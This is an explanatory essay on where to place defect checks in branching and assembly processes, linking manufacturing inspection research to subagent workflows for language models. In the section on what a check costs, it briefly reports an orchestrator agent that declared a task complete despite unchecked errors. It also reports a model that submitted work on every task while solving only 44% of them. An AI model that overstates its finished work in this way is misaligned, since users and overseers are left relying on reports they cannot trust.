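# Where to place inspections in branching and assembly networks, and in multi-agent workflows

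## The choice: check the parts, the whole, or a few points in between

Inspection placement is the problem of deciding where to check for defects in a process with several steps. Production researchers have worked on it since the 1960s and 1970s. It now also arises in software that runs on large language models, because such software often splits a task among several models and then combines their answers. An error can occur in any of the pieces or when they are combined. The designer can check every piece, only the finished result, or a few points in between.

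Suppose someone asks a coding agent (a language model that can write files and run commands) for a program that reads bank statements and prints a monthly spending report. The agent divides the job into four modules: a reader for the bank's files, a currency converter, a sorter that puts payments into categories, and a layout module for the report. It assigns each module to another agent, called a *subagent*, and joins the results into one program. The agent that divides, assigns and joins is the *orchestrator*, though an ordinary program can also fill that role. A desk lamp factory is organized the same way, with four lines that make bases, arms, sockets and shades and a last station that screws them together. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026), a guide for developers, also compares agent workflows to an assembly line, where workers make their own decisions at their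 stations within a flow designed beforehand.

Commercial coding agents already work like this. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) studied OpenAI's Codex, in which a main agent can start subagents that each keep their own conversation, work on the same files and report back. On randomly drawn tasks, the subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost of a single agent. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three such products on 354 tasks with and without subagents. The runs with subagents used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens (words or pieces of words, the units in which providers bill), and extra checks add to that cost.

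### Lines, networks and graphs

The shape of a process determines which steps can pass a defect to which others. Four shapes matter here.

- A *serial line* sends every item through the same stages in the same order: cut → drill → paint → pack.
- In an *assembly network* separate lines join, so that one stage has several suppliers: base, arm, socket, shade → final assembly. Rezaei-Malek, Mohammadi and colleagues (2018), in *A review on optimisation of part quality inspection planning*, call this a convergent structure: a stage may have many predecessors but at most one successor.
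- *Branching* is the reverse, with one stage's output feeding several later stages: plan → reader, converter, sorter, layout. A mistake in the plan can reach all four modules at once.
- A *task graph* can contain all of these. It is a directed graph without cycles whose nodes are subtasks and whose edges show which output feeds which subtask: plan → (reader, converter, sorter, layout) → merge → program.

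A *part* is the output of one branch before merging, such as a lamp base or the currency converter. The *merge* is the step that combines several parts into one output. A node's *fan-in* is the number of inputs it receives from other nodes, which is four for the merge in the example and one for each module.

The graph has no cycles, even though rejected work goes back, because it describes the dependencies between subtasks and not the history of a run. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent workflows, separates the graph from the execution trace, which records what happened when the graph ran, including retries, tool failures and accumulated costs.

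### What a check does and what it costs

A check compares an item with its requirements and rejects it if it has a *defect*, an error that makes the part or the combined result unacceptable. Rejection triggers *rework*, which means repairing or remaking the item. A *part check* examines one part before the merge, while a *final check* examines only the combined result.

According to Rezaei-Malek and colleagues, a factory can send a rejected item back to an earlier stage, repair it to a lower grade, replace it or scrap it. Agent workflows have close equivalents. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriMAP, a system in which a subagent whose output fails its check gets up to three attempts by default, with the results of earlier attempts added to its instructions. If all of them fail, the planner draws up a new plan and execution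 starts again from the beginning, which is roughly equivalent to scrapping the item.

Checks also make mistakes. *Inspection procedures in manufacturing processes* (Genta, Galetto and Franceschini, 2020) distinguishes the wrong rejection of a good unit from the wrong acceptance of a bad one. A wrong rejection leads to needless rework. The *detection rate* is the probability that a check flags a defect that is present, so at a rate of 0.8, one defect in five is wrongly accepted. The rate depends on where the checker looks. In one run that Li and colleagues examined, four subagents of the coding agent Kimi Code wrote separate modules of a library, much as in the spending-report example. After joining the modules, the orchestrator compared the program's normal output and exit codes with what the task required. Although it already knew that the program simplified its exception output, it ignored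 the separate channel for error messages, so its detection rate for defects visible only there was zero. It then declared the task complete.

A check can take longer and cost more than the work it checks. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) measured several kinds of language-model checker across different types of task. A single checker on a single output multiplied the waiting time by up to 28.9 and the monetary cost by up to 53.2, compared with running the same task unchecked. These are the highest figures they measured, and many checks add far less, but a designer who puts such a checker on each of four modules incurs that overhead four times.

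Delays from checks add up differently from their costs. Four part checks can run in parallel, so they delay the merge only by the time the slowest one takes. A final check cannot start until the merge is finished, so it delays delivery by its full length, and under a deadline it may never happen. Li and colleagues describe a run in which Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences. After 17.5 minutes, the orchestrator assigned 22 subcommands to 20 subagents and waited for the whole batch, assuming each subagent could run for two hours. Two reported back, and the deadline cut off the other 18. The orchestrator never reached its planned integration and final tests. The program was missing some commands and passed 92 of 440 official tests.

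### Tests, judges and self-review

Agent workflows mostly rely on three kinds of checker, and they differ a good deal in what they cost and what they can catch.

An *executable test* is code that runs against the output and passes or fails it. For the currency converter, it might enter 100 dollars at a known rate and compare the answer with the correct amount. Such tests take little compute and give the same result every time, but the requirement has to be something that can be written as code, which depends heavily on the task. Xu and colleagues have their planner write either Python tests or plain-language criteria for each subtask. On a set of hard programming problems, the system ran about 14 Python tests and 2.4 plain-language checks per task. On questions that require evidence from several documents, it ran 0.25 Python tests and 7.4 plain-language checks.

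A *model acting as judge* checks the plain-language criteria. This is a language model that reads the output and decides whether it is acceptable. It can assess whether a summary is faithful or a category sensible, which a short piece of code cannot do. But it can be wrong, and more checking does not reliably help. Ro and colleagues found cases in which extra checking lowered accuracy. Anthropic advises developers to use a deterministic tool where one exists, and to cap the number of rounds when a judge sends work back for revision, since the judge may keep finding minor faults long after quality has stopped improving.

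In *self-review*, the model that produced the output criticises and revises it. This needs no second model, though a model that misread its instructions may misread them again. Self-review works better when the model can compare its output with something external. On one hard task in the study by Lyu and colleagues, rebuilding a database schema tool, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent stopped with 47% of the hidden tests passing. A one-sentence instruction to probe the original program first and check every recorded behaviour before finishing raised this to 75%. With subagents, the figure was 77%. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol reached 88% as a single agent without the added instruction.

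Some recent designs combine different kinds of checks. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) presents a system in which language models turn the task into explicit claims, propose checks and audit the evidence, but no model can award a pass directly. A check that fails to run counts as "not verified".

### The arithmetic of merging

Suppose each of *n* parts is defective with probability *p*, independently of the others, and merging them neither adds nor removes defects. Then all the parts are sound with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is also the chance that the combined result has no *inherited* defects, meaning defects that come from its parts.

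| Probability that a part is defective | 4 parts, all sound | 10 parts, all sound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 66% | 35% |
| 0.05 | 81% | 60% |
| 0.01 | 96% | 90% |

If subagents get 90% of modules right, the spending-report program therefore has a two-in-three chance of containing no inherited defect. With ten modules, the chance drops to about one in three. For a ten-module program to be right 90% of the time, each module can fail only about 1% of the time.

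When the four-part program fails, the fault usually lies in a single module. At *p* = 0.1, the probability of exactly one defective module is 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³, or about 0.29, and the total probability of failure is 0.34. So in about 85% of failures, three of the four modules are fine. A final check that only reports failure does not identify the defective module. Finding that module is called *tracing*, and without tracing the orchestrator may have to order all four again.

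### Parts that complete each other and parts that repeat each other

All of this holds for *complementary* parts, such as the four modules or the parts of the lamp, where the result needs every part. *Duplicate* parts are several attempts at the same thing. For example, the orchestrator might have four subagents each write the entire program and then keep the best version, or it might ask several subagents the same question and take the majority answer. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls the complementary arrangement sectioning and the duplicate one voting.

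Unlike complementary parts, which add ways to fail, extra duplicates add protection as long as their errors are independent. Suppose three subagents answer the same yes-or-no question, each wrong with probability 0.1 and independently of the others. The majority is wrong only if at least two of them are, which has probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. With five subagents, the probability falls below 0.01. The vote is itself a sort of check, since it compares the parts with one another, but it needs comparable answers, and four different programs are hard to put to a majority vote.

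In some real runs, agents produce duplicate work that later becomes complementary. Li and colleagues report a task in which a Codex orchestrator and its subagent each built a replacement for the same game environment. The orchestrator then took the map behaviour from the subagent's version and kept its own handling of the communication protocol, so the two duplicates became complementary parts. The result passed 292 of 391 tests. The run without subagents produced a program that did not build.

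### Three placements

In the spending-report example, one option is to check all four modules before the merge, as Xu and colleagues do by attaching tests to each subtask in the plan. Another is to run a single check on the finished program. A third is to check only a few nodes, as Ro and colleagues do, because they consider checking everything too expensive and checking only the last node too late. Factories face the same choice. *Inspection for Circuit Board Assembly* studies a plant that had to decide at which stages to test its boards, using noisy measurements, to keep down the combined cost of testing, repair and faulty boards shipped to customers.

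The disagreement is partly about cost. Rezaei-Malek and colleagues note that in a factory, inspecting after every stage may cost more than early detection saves, while inspecting only at the end can mean repeating every stage because of a fault in the first. Which is worse for a multi-agent workflow depends on how the resources needed for a check compare with those needed to rerun one subagent, and on how often a fault can be traced to its source.

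The defenders of each option also make different assumptions about how defects behave. Those who check parts assume that a part's faults are visible before the merge. That assumption fails if, for example, the converter returns amounts in cents and the layout module expects whole dollars, but each passes its own tests. This is an *interaction defect*, a defect in the combined result of parts that are each acceptable on their own. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) reproduces such failures in code that merges without any textual conflict. Those who check only the whole assume that the final check can still detect a bad part after the merge. Those who check a few points in between need to know beforehand which nodes do the most damage when they fail. The formula (1 − *p*)^*n* holds only if the subagents' errors are independent, which is doubtful when all four run on the same model and work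 from the same plan.

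## How production research places inspections when lines branch and merge

Most research on where to inspect deals with serial lines. Mandroli, Shrivastava and Ding (2006), in *A survey of inspection strategy and sensor distribution studies in discrete-part manufacturing*, classified 58 papers from 1964 to 2004. Forty-nine cover serial lines, four cover assembly networks and six cover other networks (one paper covers both a serial line and an assembly network). Rezaei-Malek and colleagues reviewed 89 papers in a later survey of work up to 2017, and found that serial lines were still studied far more than other structures, although most real factories combine serial and nonserial structures. They say this is because researchers can easily write down how defects travel along a line, but tracing a defect back to its origin becomes mathematically complex once lines have joined.

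The ten papers on networks are relevant to two questions that also arise for a task graph. The first is whether inspecting only some of the items at a station is ever worthwhile, and the second is how to find the cheapest set of inspection stations without trying every combination.

### Following defects through a network

*Optimal Screening Plans for Nonserial Production Systems* (Britney, 1972) models a general network of *n* production stages with potential inspection stations. The designer chooses a screening level for each station, from 0 (inspect nothing) to 1 (inspect everything), to minimize the total expected cost of inspecting items, repairing the defects found and letting the remaining defects through. According to the tables of Mandroli and colleagues, the model assumes that inspectors never make mistakes, that several types of defect arise at known constant rates, and that only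 some are repairable.

To calculate a plan's cost, the designer must know how many defects the stations catch and how many get past all of them. Britney calculated these numbers with *absorbing Markov chains*. A Markov chain is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another, and a state is absorbing if nothing leaves it. In a simple example, a defective item moves from stage to stage until an inspector catches it or a customer receives it, and both outcomes are absorbing states.

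Suppose the lamp factory cuts steel tube and sends 60% of the pieces to the arm line and 40% to the base line. The arm line inspects every piece and the base line inspects half. The probability of catching a badly cut piece is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, so one bad piece in five ends up in a lamp that the factory sells. For a larger network, the designer builds two matrices. *Q* holds the probabilities that a defect moves from one stage to another, and *R* holds the probabilities that it moves from a stage to an absorbing state, where its path ends. Each entry of the product (*I* − *Q*)⁻¹*R*, where *I* is the identity matrix, is the probability that a defect starting at a given stage reaches a given ending. To find the expected cost of the plan, the designer multiplies these probabilities by the number of defects starting at each stage and the cost of each ending, sums the results, and adds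 the cost of the inspections.

### Why stations inspect everything or nothing

Since a screening level can be any number between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many plans to compare. Britney showed that if the cost function is *quasi-concave*, the cheapest plan is to inspect either everything or nothing at each station, so all other plans can be ignored.

A function *f* is quasi-concave if, between any two points *x* and *y*, it never falls below the lower of its values at those points:

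*f*(λ*x* + (1 − λ)*y*) ≥ min(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) for every λ between 0 and 1.

With one station, setting *x* = 0 and *y* = 1 shows that partial inspection costs at least as much as the cheaper of inspecting nothing and inspecting everything. With several stations, the possible plans form a cube whose corners are the plans that inspect either everything or nothing at each station. Every other plan is a weighted average of corners, so it costs at least as much as the cheapest corner.

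Costs take this shape when each additional inspection is cheaper than the one before, for instance because someone has to set up the equipment first. Suppose 10 of every 100 lamp sockets are defective and each missed defect costs 6. At screening level *x*, missed defects cost 60(1 − *x*) per 100 sockets. The table compares an inspection cost of 40√*x*, which rises more and more slowly, with one of 80*x*², which rises faster and faster, as it might if inspectors had to work overtime.

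| Share of sockets inspected | Total cost if inspection gets cheaper | Total cost if inspection gets dearer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 60 |
| 25% | 65 | 50 |
| 50% | 58 | 50 |
| 75% | 50 | 60 |
| 100% | 40 | 80 |

When the cost per inspection falls with volume, inspecting a quarter of the sockets is worse than inspecting none, because the factory pays for the expensive early inspections and still lets most of the defects through. It should inspect every socket instead. When the cost per inspection rises with volume, the all-or-nothing result fails, and the best choice is to inspect 37.5% of the sockets, at a total cost of 48.75.

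A linear cost also has its minimum at one end of its range. Research on serial lines had already used this fact. *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort* (Lindsay and Bishop, 1964) found that the cheapest program lies at an extreme point, and *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans* (White, 1966) gave conditions under which every stage should inspect the whole batch or none of it. Most of the later literature assumes linear costs. Rezaei-Malek and colleagues found only two papers with a nonlinear inspection cost, one of them Britney's.

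An agent workflow that runs once produces a single converter module, so a screening level of 0.5 can only mean tossing a coin to decide whether to check it. If the check has a fixed cost and there is no budget limit, the expected cost of the coin toss is halfway between the expected costs of always checking and never checking, so it can't be lower than the smaller of the two.

The all-or-nothing result leaves 2^*n* plans for *n* stations, which is 1,024 for ten stations and over a billion for thirty. Britney searched them by *branch and bound*, which settles the stations one at a time and abandons a partial plan once no way of completing it can beat the best plan found so far. Suppose a designer with ten stations already has a complete plan that costs 28. If the decisions at the first three stations commit the factory to spending at least 30, the designer can skip all 128 plans that begin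 with those decisions.

### Fallible inspectors and limited effort

The assumption of perfect inspection fits a language model judge poorly. *The Optimal Allocation of Inspection Effort in a Class of Nonserial Production Systems* (Yum and McDowell, 1981) drops it. Mandroli and colleagues describe the paper's model as one in which inspectors can wrongly reject or accept items, inspectors may repeat a test, and every defect can be repaired. The all-or-nothing result still holds in this model if inspected and uninspected items go back into one pool and inspection effort is unlimited.

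A short calculation shows why inspection errors need not disturb the result. Suppose a share *q* of the items arriving at a station is defective, and the station inspects a share *x* of them at a cost of *c* each. The inspector has a detection rate *d* and wrongly rejects a share *a* of the good items. Rework costs *r* and always produces a sound item. Then, per item,

- the station costs *x*[*c* + *r*(*dq* + *a*(1 − *q*))], and
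- the share of defective items leaving it is *q*(1 − *dx*).

Both expressions are straight lines in *x*. The errors *a* and 1 − *d* change the slopes but do not bend the lines. If branches fail independently, a merge multiplies their probabilities of being sound, and each probability depends only on the stations in its own branch. The total cost is therefore a straight line in *x* when all other stations are held fixed. The designer can set *x* to whichever of 0 or 1 gives the lower cost without raising the total above its original value. Repeating this at each station gives an all-or-nothing plan that costs no more than the original.

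This argument fails under a budget, because raising *x* at one station requires lowering it at another. Suppose the factory has 100 bases and 100 arms, and 10% of each are defective. It can do at most 100 inspections in total. Inspection is perfect, and inspectors repair every defect they find.

| Use of the 100 inspections | Defective lamps per 100 |
|---|---|
| All the bases, none of the arms | 10 |
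| Half the bases and half the arms, then mix | 9.75 |
| Half the bases and half the arms, then join inspected bases to inspected arms | 9.5 |

Every plan leaves ten defective parts on average. If all ten are arms, they spoil ten different lamps. If some are bases and some are arms, a defective base and a defective arm occasionally end up in the same lamp and spoil only one. This happens more often when the inspected parts are kept separate from the uninspected ones, because all the remaining defects then fall in half of the lamps. The differences are small here, but they grow with the defect rate. If half of all parts were defective, the three plans would leave 50, 43.75 and 37.5 defective lamps on average.

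So partial inspection can be the best choice under a limited budget, and a model that pools everything leaves out the gain from matching. A team that runs the same agent workflow thousands of times on a fixed checking budget has the same kind of limit.

### A dynamic programme for an assembly tree

*Dynamic programming* solves a large problem by solving each piece once and reusing the answers. On a serial line the pieces follow one another, so White's *Shortest Route Models for the Allocation of Inspection Effort* (1969) could treat the best plan as the shortest route through a diagram. An assembly network is shaped like a tree, and nothing done in one branch affects another before they meet. *Inspection Allocation in Manufacturing Systems Using Stochastic Search Techniques* (Viswanadham, Sharma and Taneja, 1996) reports that Garcia-Diaz, Foster and Bonyuet published a dynamic programme in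 1984 for networks whose stages each have two inputs.

The lamp factory can show how a method of this type works. Suppose it joins a base and an arm into a stand, joins a socket and a shade into a head, and then joins the stand to the head. Each part is defective with probability 0.10, independently of the others. Joining adds no defects, rework always succeeds and inspectors never reject a good item. The other figures, all invented, are these:

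| Item checked | Cost of the check | Detection rate | Cost of rework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part | 1 | 80% | 5 |
| Stand or head | 2 | 60% | 12 |
| Finished lamp | 3 | 60% | 20 |

The factory can check four parts, two subassemblies and the finished lamp. That makes seven yes-or-no decisions and 128 plans.

For every item, the designer records the cost so far and the probability that the item is defective. An unchecked part has the pair (0, 0.10). Checking it costs 1, plus an expected 0.8 × 0.10 × 5 = 0.40 for rework, and lowers the defect probability to 0.02, so a checked part has the pair (1.40, 0.02).

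When two parts are joined, their costs add and their probabilities of being sound multiply as before. The designer calculates each case with and without an inspection of the stand.

| Parts checked | Stand checked | Cost | Probability of a defect | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0 | 0.190 | keep |
| One | No | 1.40 | 0.118 | keep |
| Both | No | 2.80 | 0.040 | keep |
| None | Yes | 3.37 | 0.076 | drop |
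| One | Yes | 4.25 | 0.047 | drop |
| Both | Yes | 5.09 | 0.016 | keep |

Two of the pairs are *dominated*, meaning that another pair is at least as good on both counts and better on one. Checking only the stand costs 3.37 and leaves a defect probability of 0.076, while checking both parts costs less and leaves 0.040. The designer can discard dominated pairs regardless of later decisions, because a stand that is more likely to be defective can only raise later costs.

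The lamp's head has the same four surviving pairs, so the last merge has 16 combinations, each with or without a final check. For example, using only the four part checks costs 5.60 and leaves 7.8% of lamps defective. The designer doesn't need to know the cost of selling a defective lamp until this point.

| Cost of selling a defective lamp | Cheapest plan | Expected cost per lamp |
|---|---|---|
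| 20 | No checks | 6.88 |
| 50 | The four parts | 9.48 |
| 200 | The four parts and the finished lamp | 15.74 |
| 1,000 | All seven checks | 26.12 |

A final check alone is never the best option in this example, because four part checks cost less and leave fewer lamps defective. The final check costs 7.13, including rework, and leaves 13.8% of lamps defective. This result depends on the assumed figures. If only 1% of the parts were defective, the final check would cost 3.47 and the four part checks 4.16, although the final check would let through about twice as many defective lamps.

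In a tree this small, the method only reduces 128 plans to 32 final comparisons. A tree with 64 parts that merge in pairs has 127 possible checks and about 10³⁸ plans. The lists of pairs can also grow long, but the designer can round the probabilities to three decimals and keep the cheapest pair for each value. Each list then has at most about 1,000 entries, so each of the 63 merges takes about a million combinations. Rounding makes the answer slightly approximate, and the work grows in proportion to the number of merges.

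The example fixes the defect rate in advance. Zheng (2000), in *Dynamic Quality Control in Assembly Systems*, instead studied a product with two components made in batches, where the share of defective units varies randomly from batch to batch. The factory knows only the distribution of that share, and it inspects and repairs components before final assembly. Zheng found simple threshold policies that come close to the lowest possible cost. Mandroli and colleagues class this as dynamic inspection, in which the inspector examines items one at a time and decides along the way how to treat the batch. An orchestrator could work similarly when it does not know how reliable its subagents are on a new kind of task.

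### What goes wrong when branches share a supplier

The dynamic programme multiplies probabilities at every merge, which is correct only if the branches fail independently, and branches with a common supplier may not. In a factory the problem is often limited, because each piece of steel tube goes into either an arm or a base, so only a fault that runs through a whole batch of tube reaches both lines. But an orchestrator's plan is text, so all four subagents can receive a copy of the same mistake.

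Suppose the plan for the spending-report program has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a wrong plan spoils all four modules. Each module also has a 5% chance of an error of its own. A module is then defective with probability 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. The program is sound if the plan is right and no module has an error of its own, which has probability 0.95⁵, or 77%. A designer who treats the modules as independent would instead calculate 0.9025⁴, or 66%.

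The tree method therefore overstates how often runs fail and understates how often all four modules are defective together. If defects were independent, all four would be defective in about one run in 11,000. With the shared plan, all four are defective in one run in 20, which is more than a fifth of all failures, and remaking a single module does not help in those runs.

Whether the dependence matters is partly determined by how defects cause harm. The expected number of defective modules is 4 × 0.0975 = 0.39 with or without a shared plan, so the designer can ignore the dependence if every defective module does the same amount of harm. Expected flows of defects, such as those a Markov chain provides, are then enough. But a user with a broken program usually does not care whether one module is wrong or four, so the expected harm from broken programs depends on how the defects cluster.

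The shared plan also undermines the rule for dropping dominated pairs. Suppose a plan error with probability 0.10 makes both the converter and the layout module wrong, say by naming the wrong currency. The converter has a further 9% chance of an arithmetic error, and the layout module has no other faults. The designer can afford one of two equally expensive checks on the converter:

- An arithmetic test finds and fixes every arithmetic error. The converter is then defective with probability 0.10.
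- A comparison with the bank's documents finds and fixes the wrong currency in the converter, but not in the layout module. The converter is then defective with probability 0.09.

The dynamic programme drops the arithmetic test because it costs the same as the comparison but leaves its branch with a higher probability of failure, 0.10 instead of 0.09. Yet the arithmetic test gives the better plan. The two modules can then only fail together, so the program is defective with probability 0.10, whereas after the comparison they fail independently and the probability is 1 − 0.91 × 0.90 = 0.181. The method discards the better plan because it keeps only one probability per branch, which doesn't show whether the two branches' failures coincide.

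Bookkeeping is also a problem, because a check on the plan would appear in the list of every branch that uses the plan. The merge could then count the check four times, or combine a converter built from a checked plan with a layout module built from an unchecked one.

The designer can repair the method by first deciding whether to check the plan, then recording two defect probabilities for each branch, one for a sound plan and one for a defective plan. At the merge, the designer multiplies within each case, then averages over the two cases at the end. But *k* shared suppliers give 2^*k* cases, so ten suppliers require 1,024 probabilities per pair. Few inspection placements are worse than another on all of these probabilities, so the designer can rule out hardly any.

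The methods tabulated by Mandroli and colleagues are consistent with this. Three of the four papers on assembly networks use dynamic programming, and none of the six on other networks does. The tables list Britney, as well as Yum and McDowell, under integer programming (optimisation over whole-number choices). Elmaghraby's 1986 *Comments on a DP model for the optimal inspection strategy* also concerns a nonserial model. Penn and Raviv (2004), in *Optimizing the Quality Control Station Configuration*, describe it as a model in which each stage has a known and constant probability of acceptable output, and inspection is an either-or decision. Their own model is a serial line with independent failures, and they name both assembly lines and dependent failures as subjects for further research.

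A reliable check on the shared supplier removes much of the error that comes from assuming independence. If a check on the plan finds and corrects 80% of its errors, the chance that a wrong plan reaches the subagents falls from 5% to 1%. The program is then sound with probability 81%, and assuming independence gives an estimate of 78%. The gap shrinks from 11 percentage points to about 2. This is one reason to consider heavily used nodes first when choosing a few to check.

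### Search methods for larger networks

For networks too large for exact methods, researchers turned to *heuristics*, procedures that usually find a good plan but don't guarantee the best one. Viswanadham and colleagues tested two heuristics on inspection plans written as strings of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each station with an inspection. The all-or-nothing result makes this a natural format.

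A *genetic algorithm* keeps a population of such strings, copies the cheaper plans more often, splices pairs and occasionally flips a digit. *Simulated annealing* works on one plan at a time, adding or removing a single inspection at each step. It always accepts a change that lowers the cost, and accepts one that raises the cost by Δ with probability exp(−Δ/*T*). The "temperature" *T* falls during the search, so early on the search can escape a plan that is only locally the best.

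On a problem with 30 stages, the genetic algorithm ran for 1,020 generations with a population of ten, or roughly 10,000 evaluations. A full enumeration would take more than a billion. Viswanadham and colleagues concluded that the genetic algorithm does better on small and medium problems and simulated annealing does better on large ones. Their evidence for large problems is weak, because the two methods differed by around 1% at 20 and 25 stages, whereas the genetic algorithm was about 14 times as fast at five stages.

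Other groups got similar savings in computing time. *Planning quality inspection operations in multistage manufacturing systems with inspection errors* (Lee and Unnikrishnan, 1998) models a factory in which different types of part visit the machines in different orders. Its three heuristics came close to the optimum found by complete enumeration, with much less computation. *Allocation of quality control stations in multistage manufacturing systems* (Shetwan, Vitanov and Tjahjono, 2011) also compares a heuristic with complete enumeration, and the heuristic found acceptable plans significantly faster. *A genetic algorithm with tournament selection for optimising inspection allocation* (Korytkowski, 2011) applies a genetic algorithm to products that compete for the same workstations. Sharing workstations creates queues, which is a different problem from a shared supplier passing the same defect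 to several branches.

The surveys show a move away from exact methods. Dynamic programming accounts for 40% of the papers reviewed by Mandroli and colleagues, but 29% of those in a larger, later survey by Rezaei-Malek and colleagues, who found no exact method for large problems.

Search methods have another advantage for branching networks: they need only a cost for each inspection plan they try, however the designer calculates it. Viswanadham and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of the two branches at each merge, as if they were independent. But a designer could replace that formula with a simulation that draws an error in the modules' shared plan once and passes it to every module, which would account correctly for dependent failures.

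Many agent workflows don't need even a heuristic, because a computer can simulate every combination of checks. The spending-report program has six outputs that the orchestrator could check: the plan, the four modules and the finished program. That gives 64 combinations, and a computer can simulate each one thousands of times in a few seconds. Even 20 possible checks give only about a million combinations. It is harder to obtain the simulation's inputs, such as how often the plan is wrong and what share of errors each check finds. Penn and Raviv point out that a factory can estimate its failure probabilities with standard techniques from reliability engineering. But a factory makes the same lamp thousands of times, whereas an orchestrator may draw up a new task graph for every request and have few past runs to estimate from.

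## The case for checking every subagent's output before merging

A designer with too few past runs to estimate failure rates can still check each subagent's output before anything else uses it. The main argument for doing so is that a defect is easiest to fix before other work depends on it. If the currency converter in the spending-report program applies the wrong exchange rate and the orchestrator catches the error before the merge, one subagent redoes one module. If three later subtasks have already used the converter's figures, the orchestrator may have to rerun all four subtasks.

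Errors also become harder to recognize as agents pass them on. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes an error as gaining authority each time an agent relays it. An agent that receives a total for March can't easily tell whether the agent that sent it calculated the number or guessed.

A small output with a stated requirement should be easier to judge than a large one. Hsiao, Roberts and Smith (2025), in *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows*, make a related argument for ProcLLM, a system that completes tasks in a fixed order of steps. When it plans a trip, it can't move past the outbound flight until a separate model call confirms that its notes contain a flight number and cost for the right route and date. A model completes a step only if it gets every action in the step right, so its chance of success is the product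 of the chances for the individual actions. Hsiao and colleagues assume in their analysis that each of these chances rises when the model is given only the material for that step. If so, the same should hold for a model that checks the step. Their experiments don't separate the effect of the checks from that of the procedure.

The argument also assumes that someone has stated the requirement. According to *FLARE* (2026), which presents a method for testing multi-agent systems, agents' specifications are usually scattered across prompts, agent descriptions, code comments and configuration files.

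Checking each output before merging also shows which subagent made a faulty part, so the orchestrator can send it back to that subagent. The subagent's own report is a poor substitute for this check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) cites 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work every time but solved only 44% of the tasks, according to an external test.

### Tests written by the planner

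VeriMAP, the system built by Xu and colleagues, puts all of this into practice. It deals with scattered specifications by having one model, the planner, write them. The planner reads the whole task and draws up the task graph. For every node, it writes an instruction, names the inputs and outputs, and adds a list of tests in Python or plain language. Its prompt requires the Python tests to cover the output's format and correctness, as well as edge cases such as empty lists.

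A second, cheaper model, the worker, then carries out each subtask. It sees only its own instruction and the outputs of earlier nodes, not the original task. Its output must pass every test. After a failed attempt, the worker gets the error trace from the Python test or the judge's explanation of what to correct. If all three attempts fail, the planner can replace the plan, up to five times.

Replanning discards good parts along with the bad one, which loses some of the saving from early detection. The subagent whose output is rejected also isn't always at fault, since its inputs or the test may have been wrong. The replanning prompt allows for bad inputs by including the inputs and outputs of the failed node and of two generations of its predecessors.

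Xu and colleagues compared three multi-agent systems, all with GPT-4.1 as planner and GPT-4o-mini as worker. MAP has no checks. MAP-V uses a generic check, in which a model compares each output with its subtask's instruction. VeriMAP uses the planner's tests. The benchmarks are MultiHopRAG (questions that need evidence from several news articles), HumanEval (short Python functions), BigCodeBench-Hard (harder programming with real software libraries), GSM8K (school arithmetic) and Olympiads (competition mathematics). The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three runs.

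| Benchmark | One GPT-4.1 agent | No checks | Generic check | Planner's tests | Generic check, no replanning | Planner's tests, no replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG | 68.4 | 67.0 | 77.6 | 78.2 | 73.2 | 75.4 |
| HumanEval | 90.2 | 78.9 | 89.0 | 93.9 | 86.5 | 91.2 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 36.5 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 40.5 | 28.4 | 31.1 |
| GSM8K | 91.8 | 57.2 | 87.0 | 93.6 | 82.0 | 89.2 |
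| Olympiads | 40.8 | 21.4 | 29.0 | 41.2 | 23.6 | 32.0 |

The planner's tests gave the best result on all five benchmarks. The content of a check matters a good deal. On BigCodeBench-Hard, the planner's tests added 12 points, while the generic check added nothing.

VeriMAP's gain over MAP, which has no checks, is harder to interpret. MAP also lacks VeriMAP's structured, named inputs and outputs, so part of the difference may come from cleaner handoffs. Splitting the work also lowered accuracy. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 90.0% on GSM8K, but only 57.2% when a planner divided the problems among several copies of it, so the checks there were largely repairing errors that a single agent would not have made. Compared with one GPT-4.1 agent, VeriMAP gained about ten points on MultiHopRAG but only 0.4 on Olympiads. Its lead on BigCodeBench-Hard was three tasks out of 74.

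The runs without replanning weaken the argument that checks help because local repair takes little work. Without replanning, VeriMAP's advantage over no checks falls from 12.2 points to 2.7 on BigCodeBench-Hard and from 19.8 to 10.6 on Olympiads. So on hard problems, much of the benefit came from detecting that the plan had failed and making a new one.

The appendix describes these runs as a single pass with no re-execution, in which a node's output goes to its successors even if it fails its tests. Taken literally, this means no check could have changed an answer, yet the system with the generic check scored 25 points higher on GSM8K than the one with no checks. Either the runs kept the three attempts, or the systems differ in something other than checking.

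### Where VeriMAP lost

Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other planners, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and kept GPT-4o-mini as the worker. VeriMAP again did best on Olympiads but did badly on MultiHopRAG. On Olympiads, it scored 68.4% with o3 as the planner, compared with 58.6% for o3 alone, and 47.7% with Claude as the planner, compared with 34.2% for Claude alone.

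| Planner, MultiHopRAG | The same model alone | No checks | Generic check | Planner's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 68.4 | 67.0 | 77.6 | 78.2 |
| o3 | 31.8 | 52.0 | 65.8 | 55.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.4 | 74.2 | 79.0 | 64.6 |

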